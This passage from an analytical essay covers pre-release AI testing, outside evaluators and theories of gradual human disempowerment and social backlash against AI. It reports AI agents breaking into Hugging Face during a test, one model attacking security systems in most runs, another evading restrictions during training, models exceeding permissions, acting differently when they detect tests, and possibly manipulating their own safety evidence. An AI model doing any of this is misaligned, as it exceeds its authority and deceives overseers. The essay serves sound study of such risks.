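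In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), committing the company to embedding third-party evaluators within it. ANI (2026) reported that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have since signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for outside auditors.

An embedded evaluator could watch a model while the company trains and tests it. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during a test. A reviewer who receives a report months later has to rely on what the company chose to measure. The value of the pledges will depend on details such as who pays the evaluators, what they can see, and whether they can publish criticism without permission. The evaluators still could not stop a release unless the companies agreed to give them that power.

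### What a good result leaves open

Pre-release tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, because better tools or more time might bring out abilities its testers missed. Tests can also contain accidental hints. OpenAI retired a biology test in which models had to pick out proteins that would bind to a target, partly because the name of a setting revealed that each question had only one right answer.

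Tests of behaviour can also easily miss rare failures. Suppose a model exceeds its permissions once in every 1,000 tasks. It would have about a 90% chance of getting through 100 tests without a failure, but over a million tasks it would exceed its permissions about 1,000 times.

OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes a broader simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, in which Astra still received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A model with a perfect score on one test can still have many problems elsewhere. The score is also weak evidence about the next model, as the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra showed.

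Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. This hardly affects evidence of dangerous skill, because a working attack proves ability whether or not the model recognized the test, but it does weaken evidence of good behaviour. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

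### Testing that doesn't wait for a later stage

Companies have largely replaced the single evaluation stage with repeated checks on every major model. These checks began long before superintelligence and cover several dangers separately. OpenAI tested Astra for cyberattacks in August without waiting to agree with its critics about AGI.

A later stage is still partly justified, because some models do need a delay before release, and the delay could bring the safety windfall that Bostrom describes. But the most dangerous period may come before the model is finished. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, and the one that got around OpenAI's restrictions in September was still in training. A pause that started only when a model was ready for release would have come too late to prevent either incident.

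The threshold for automated research is the closest to a boundary between stages, because crossing it could bring several other dangers sooner. Anthropic expects that AI might by then be doing much of the research behind its own safety assessments, and wants evaluators to consider whether a model could have manipulated the evidence. Repeated testing would then have to change, because a company could no longer treat the results as the independent work of its staff. But the boundary would still depend on one capability, and a model could cross it while still being poor at many other things.

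## Accounts without a threshold and the social reaction to AI

Testing each new model for dangerous skills can't prevent every kind of catastrophe. Even if companies released only systems that passed these tests and did what users asked, firms could still replace their staff with those systems, and governments could come to depend on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes from workers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence in this way, without a jump in AI's abilities or any AI system trying to seize power.

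### How people could lose influence

Economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that none of these systems can work without human labour and thought. Nobody knows how much that dependence benefits people, because it has never gone away.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Companies sell coffee because people will pay for it, and people can pay mainly because other companies need their work. If AI did the work instead, wages would shrink, and strikes and boycotts would lose most of their force.

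Competition would make this hard to avoid, since a firm that kept people in charge of every decision could lose customers to one that didn't. *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's* (Dunham, 2026) reports a workplace expert's view that employers face a prisoner's dilemma over AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would do better if all held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. Expectations can add to the pressure, because students may not train for jobs they expect machines to take, and firms may not train them either. That would leave fewer skilled people and more reason to automate.

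People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose they account for 70 of every 100 dollars spent in an economy, and AI makes that economy ten times larger. If they then spend 140 of every 1,000 dollars, they can buy twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from 70% to 14%. Kulveit and his co-authors call this relative disempowerment, and growth figures would look excellent throughout. In absolute disempowerment, which is worse, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities.

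Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas themselves. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it. AI could also produce new ideologies faster than people learn to resist them.

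Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and this has given citizens bargaining power. States funded by oil revenue have less need to listen to them, and profits from AI could have the same effect. A government with automated police would also have less reason to worry that its officers might refuse to fire on a crowd.

Oil wealth does not always weaken democracy. Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, though it already had strong democratic institutions when the money arrived. Countries may therefore have a better chance of preserving people's political rights if they protect those rights before AI profits replace people's taxes.

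### How one loss leads to another

If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income to replace lost wages, it would prevent poverty, but people would depend on the government for their income while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. Protecting citizens from AI propaganda would also shift a burden to the state, because the government would need the power to decide what people may say. Giving voters more control would help only if AI hadn't already shaped what they wanted.

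Companies that profit from automation can use the money to keep it going. They can lobby against restrictions, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and try to change public opinion. Most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that have invested heavily in advanced AI.

This account still requires AI to become better or cheaper than people at almost everything society needs. But that could happen one job at a time, with no general threshold. There might be a point after which people couldn't recover their influence, and Kulveit and his co-authors leave finding it to future research. They suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much popular content people still create, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow.

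Kulveit and colleagues also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. These measures would cost money, so companies would have a reason to evade them, and a country that adopted them alone might fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

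Gradual disempowerment could happen in a society that looks stable and prosperous. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a gradual process that ends in sudden collapse. Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a superintelligence that takes over, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can't survive a shock that it might once have absorbed.

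Her "Perfect Storm MISTER" scenario takes place in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In the scenario, fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

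An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust official information, so governments can't restore order, and they are too busy at home to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

Kasirzadeh calls the cyberattack "the tipping point". Her account therefore has a sharp boundary, but it depends on how much strain society can take, not on how intelligent AI has become. A power grid can have the same kind of boundary. Suppose ten power stations can each produce up to 100 megawatts. When demand is 800 megawatts, the grid can lose one station because the other nine need to produce only about 89 each. If demand gradually rises to 950, the same failure means each of the nine would have to produce about 106, more than it can, and they shut down one after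 another. The boundary is at 900 megawatts, the most that nine stations can produce.

AI would still need some dangerous abilities, such as attacking several grids at once. Testing for separate capabilities could therefore prevent the final shock. It would do much less about the unemployment and distrust that made the shock so destructive.

One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent, since governments kept working and most economies recovered.

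Another objection is that nobody could keep track of so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh wants separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share their data, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. But she leaves open how to set the critical thresholds, so these bodies wouldn't yet know how close society was to collapse.

### The missing opposition

In both accounts, society moves towards disaster and hardly anyone resists. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that this makes them unlikely to happen as described. He says they include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that could slow AI down. For example, a worker who loses a job to AI might vote for a party that promises to restrict it. He describes several mechanisms that could change AI's course.

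The most basic factor in the social reaction to AI is how people interpret events, because people act on what they believe. If customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, which can make it fail. Jedlička argues that the cause of a layoff matters less than what the public blames for it. Economists still disagree about whether AI has reduced hiring of young workers, but a political movement can form before they agree.

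Beliefs have more effect once people organize around them. Marx's analysis of industrial society gave workers' movements a cause, and their opponents then organized against it. Jedlička calls this mobilisation and countermobilisation, and imagines a similar conflict over AI. "AI-loyalists" would include employees and suppliers of AI companies, and others whose income depends on the industry. "Anti-AI radicals" would be people who had lost work or control over their lives. He sees early signs of resistance in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by poisoning its training data, and American screenwriters' demands for rules on its use. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than earlier workers were.

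Early decisions can also be hard to reverse, which Jedlička calls lock-in. In 1846, a British law settled the "gauge war" between railways that had laid their tracks at different widths. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one width replace more than twenty others. Choices about training data, or about whether to let anyone download a model, could shape AI for as long as these track widths have shaped railways. But lock-in can support Kulveit's argument as well as Jedlička's, because a society might lock itself into depending on AI.

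Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protection for workers and stricter AI laws, while China's government can control both the technology and what people say about it. The United States leaves more to companies. He therefore doubts that people everywhere would lose influence in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues have a good answer to this. Countries that restrained AI could lose economic and military power to those that didn't, so the differences between countries might only delay the loss of influence.

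The last two mechanisms are psychological. People may become attached to AI systems that comfort or care for them. Jedlička cites a study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded strongly with robots at home within days, although the robots couldn't speak. The children also used them as a source of security when their mothers were away. People who grew up with such companions might later defend AI. Others might feel reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that somebody seems to be taking away. A teenager whose AI carer watched everything they did might come to hate AI in general.

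The charge of passivity is partly unfair to Kulveit and his co-authors, who discuss strikes, boycotts, elections and protests and argue that AI would weaken all of them. The disagreement is about timing. Workers can threaten to strike only while employers need them, so people have the most power early on, when they have lost little and the economy may be booming. By the time the losses are obvious, much of that power may have gone. Jedlička's argument is strongest if people act early, on what they expect AI to do.

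### Reacting before the threshold

In most accounts of the singularity, AI passes some threshold and society changes as a result. Jedlička reverses the order, defining a social singularity as a break in social dynamics caused by the expected approach of a technological threshold. It occurs when the social reaction becomes strong enough to "redirect" the development, deployment or governance of AI. Protests and slow regulation are not enough by themselves.

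The expectation of a threshold can affect how people act even if the threshold is far off or doesn't exist, just as a false rumour can ruin a bank. AGI could therefore mark a political boundary even if researchers never found a level of general intelligence at which anything special happened.

The social reaction to AI could slow its development or speed it up. If enough people believed that AI was about to escape human control, they might stop its development and so keep the prediction from coming true. A government that believed the same forecasts but feared losing a race might spend more and move faster. Jedlička also accepts that society might ignore the warnings and that AI might reach the technological threshold anyway.

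### What reactions changed in 2026

An event counts as a social singularity only if people acted because they expected AI to cross a threshold and their actions changed AI's course. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) clearly meets the first condition. Its signatories, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies in one version, warned in July that AI research might soon be automated and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research.

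According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the letter sought the ability to slow down if necessary, but didn't ask anyone to do so yet. Google's Danny Sawyer thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one. Other signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Jedlička would expect these signatories to be AI-loyalists, since their livelihoods depend on the industry's growth.

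The letter's impact came from its timing as well as from expectation. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, notes that it appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Partly in response to that incident, Sam Altman said that AI development might have to slow down so that society could prepare. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, but it is hard to credit the letter with a decision that followed a serious security failure. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, still calls the letter the most important open letter in years, partly because it showed how many insiders were afraid of what automated research might bring.

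The Texas government did stop projects, but for different reasons. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres waiting to connect to the state's grid, and approvals were to stop until it was complete (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The grid operator faced an estimated 474 gigawatts of connection requests and delayed its first review of a batch of large projects (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Abbott extended the halt to environmental permits in September.

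The National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) describes the governor's concerns as grid reliability, household electricity bills and local water supplies. None of these depends on AI becoming more intelligent. If the machines were the same, a data centre running a weak chatbot would use as much water as one training a superintelligence.

Policy watchers doubted from the start that the audit would do much to limit growth (Cobler 2026, *Data center audit lacks specifics*). They seem to have been right so far. Nobody has published the audit's findings, but FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that the state's environmental agency has resumed its reviews and already given SpaceX an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre.

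The dispute may yet have a larger effect. FOX 7 Austin also reports that Abbott lost November's election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until lawmakers pass stricter rules. She takes office in January. The result doesn't show that voters chose her because of data centres, and developers could respond to a moratorium by building in other states. But local campaigns elsewhere in the country have already helped to cancel projects, so opponents can affect AI development without winning an argument about superintelligence.

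Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is closer to what Jedlička has in mind, because he wrote it in response to automated AI research that he thought was already beginning. ANI reported that he proposed global cooperation and industry coordination on the pace of progress, in addition to the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. The evaluators could improve oversight, but neither company agreed to develop AI more slowly.

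The voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed later that month has the same limitation. According to the Associated Press, it also covers internal controls and a board committee, but a company could comply fully without slowing its AI development.

OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August come closest to meeting both conditions. OpenAI changed how it developed the model because the model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, but this was a threshold for one skill, and it affected one company for a short time.

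### Whether a social singularity can be recognized

Jedlička doesn't explain how large a change must be to count as redirecting AI. The promise of outside evaluators might qualify under a generous reading, because it changed how two companies govern AI, but nothing in 2026 comes close under a strict one. Redirection has the same weakness as AGI, because people can agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether the threshold has been reached. Jedlička also doesn't claim to have turned his mechanisms into a procedure for building scenarios.

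Evidence against Jedlička's view is also hard to find. He allows that society might follow the gradual accounts for years before a revolt that nobody foresaw, so a long period without serious resistance would fit his account as well as Kulveit's. Revolutions have often surprised even the people who took part in them, so he is probably right that revolts are hard to predict, but a government can't plan for one that might come at any time or never.

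The historical evidence for Jedlička's confidence in resistance is mixed. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. These cases show that people sometimes resist new technology, but also that a revolt can fail to stop it. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived.

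Opponents of AI may have some advantages over the Luddites. A few companies build the most advanced systems, which need enormous data centres that a state can refuse to connect to its grid. But once a company releases a model for anyone to download, protesters can't destroy every copy as they might destroy a loom. Resistance could also backfire. Jedlička notes that suppressing an uprising can strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades.
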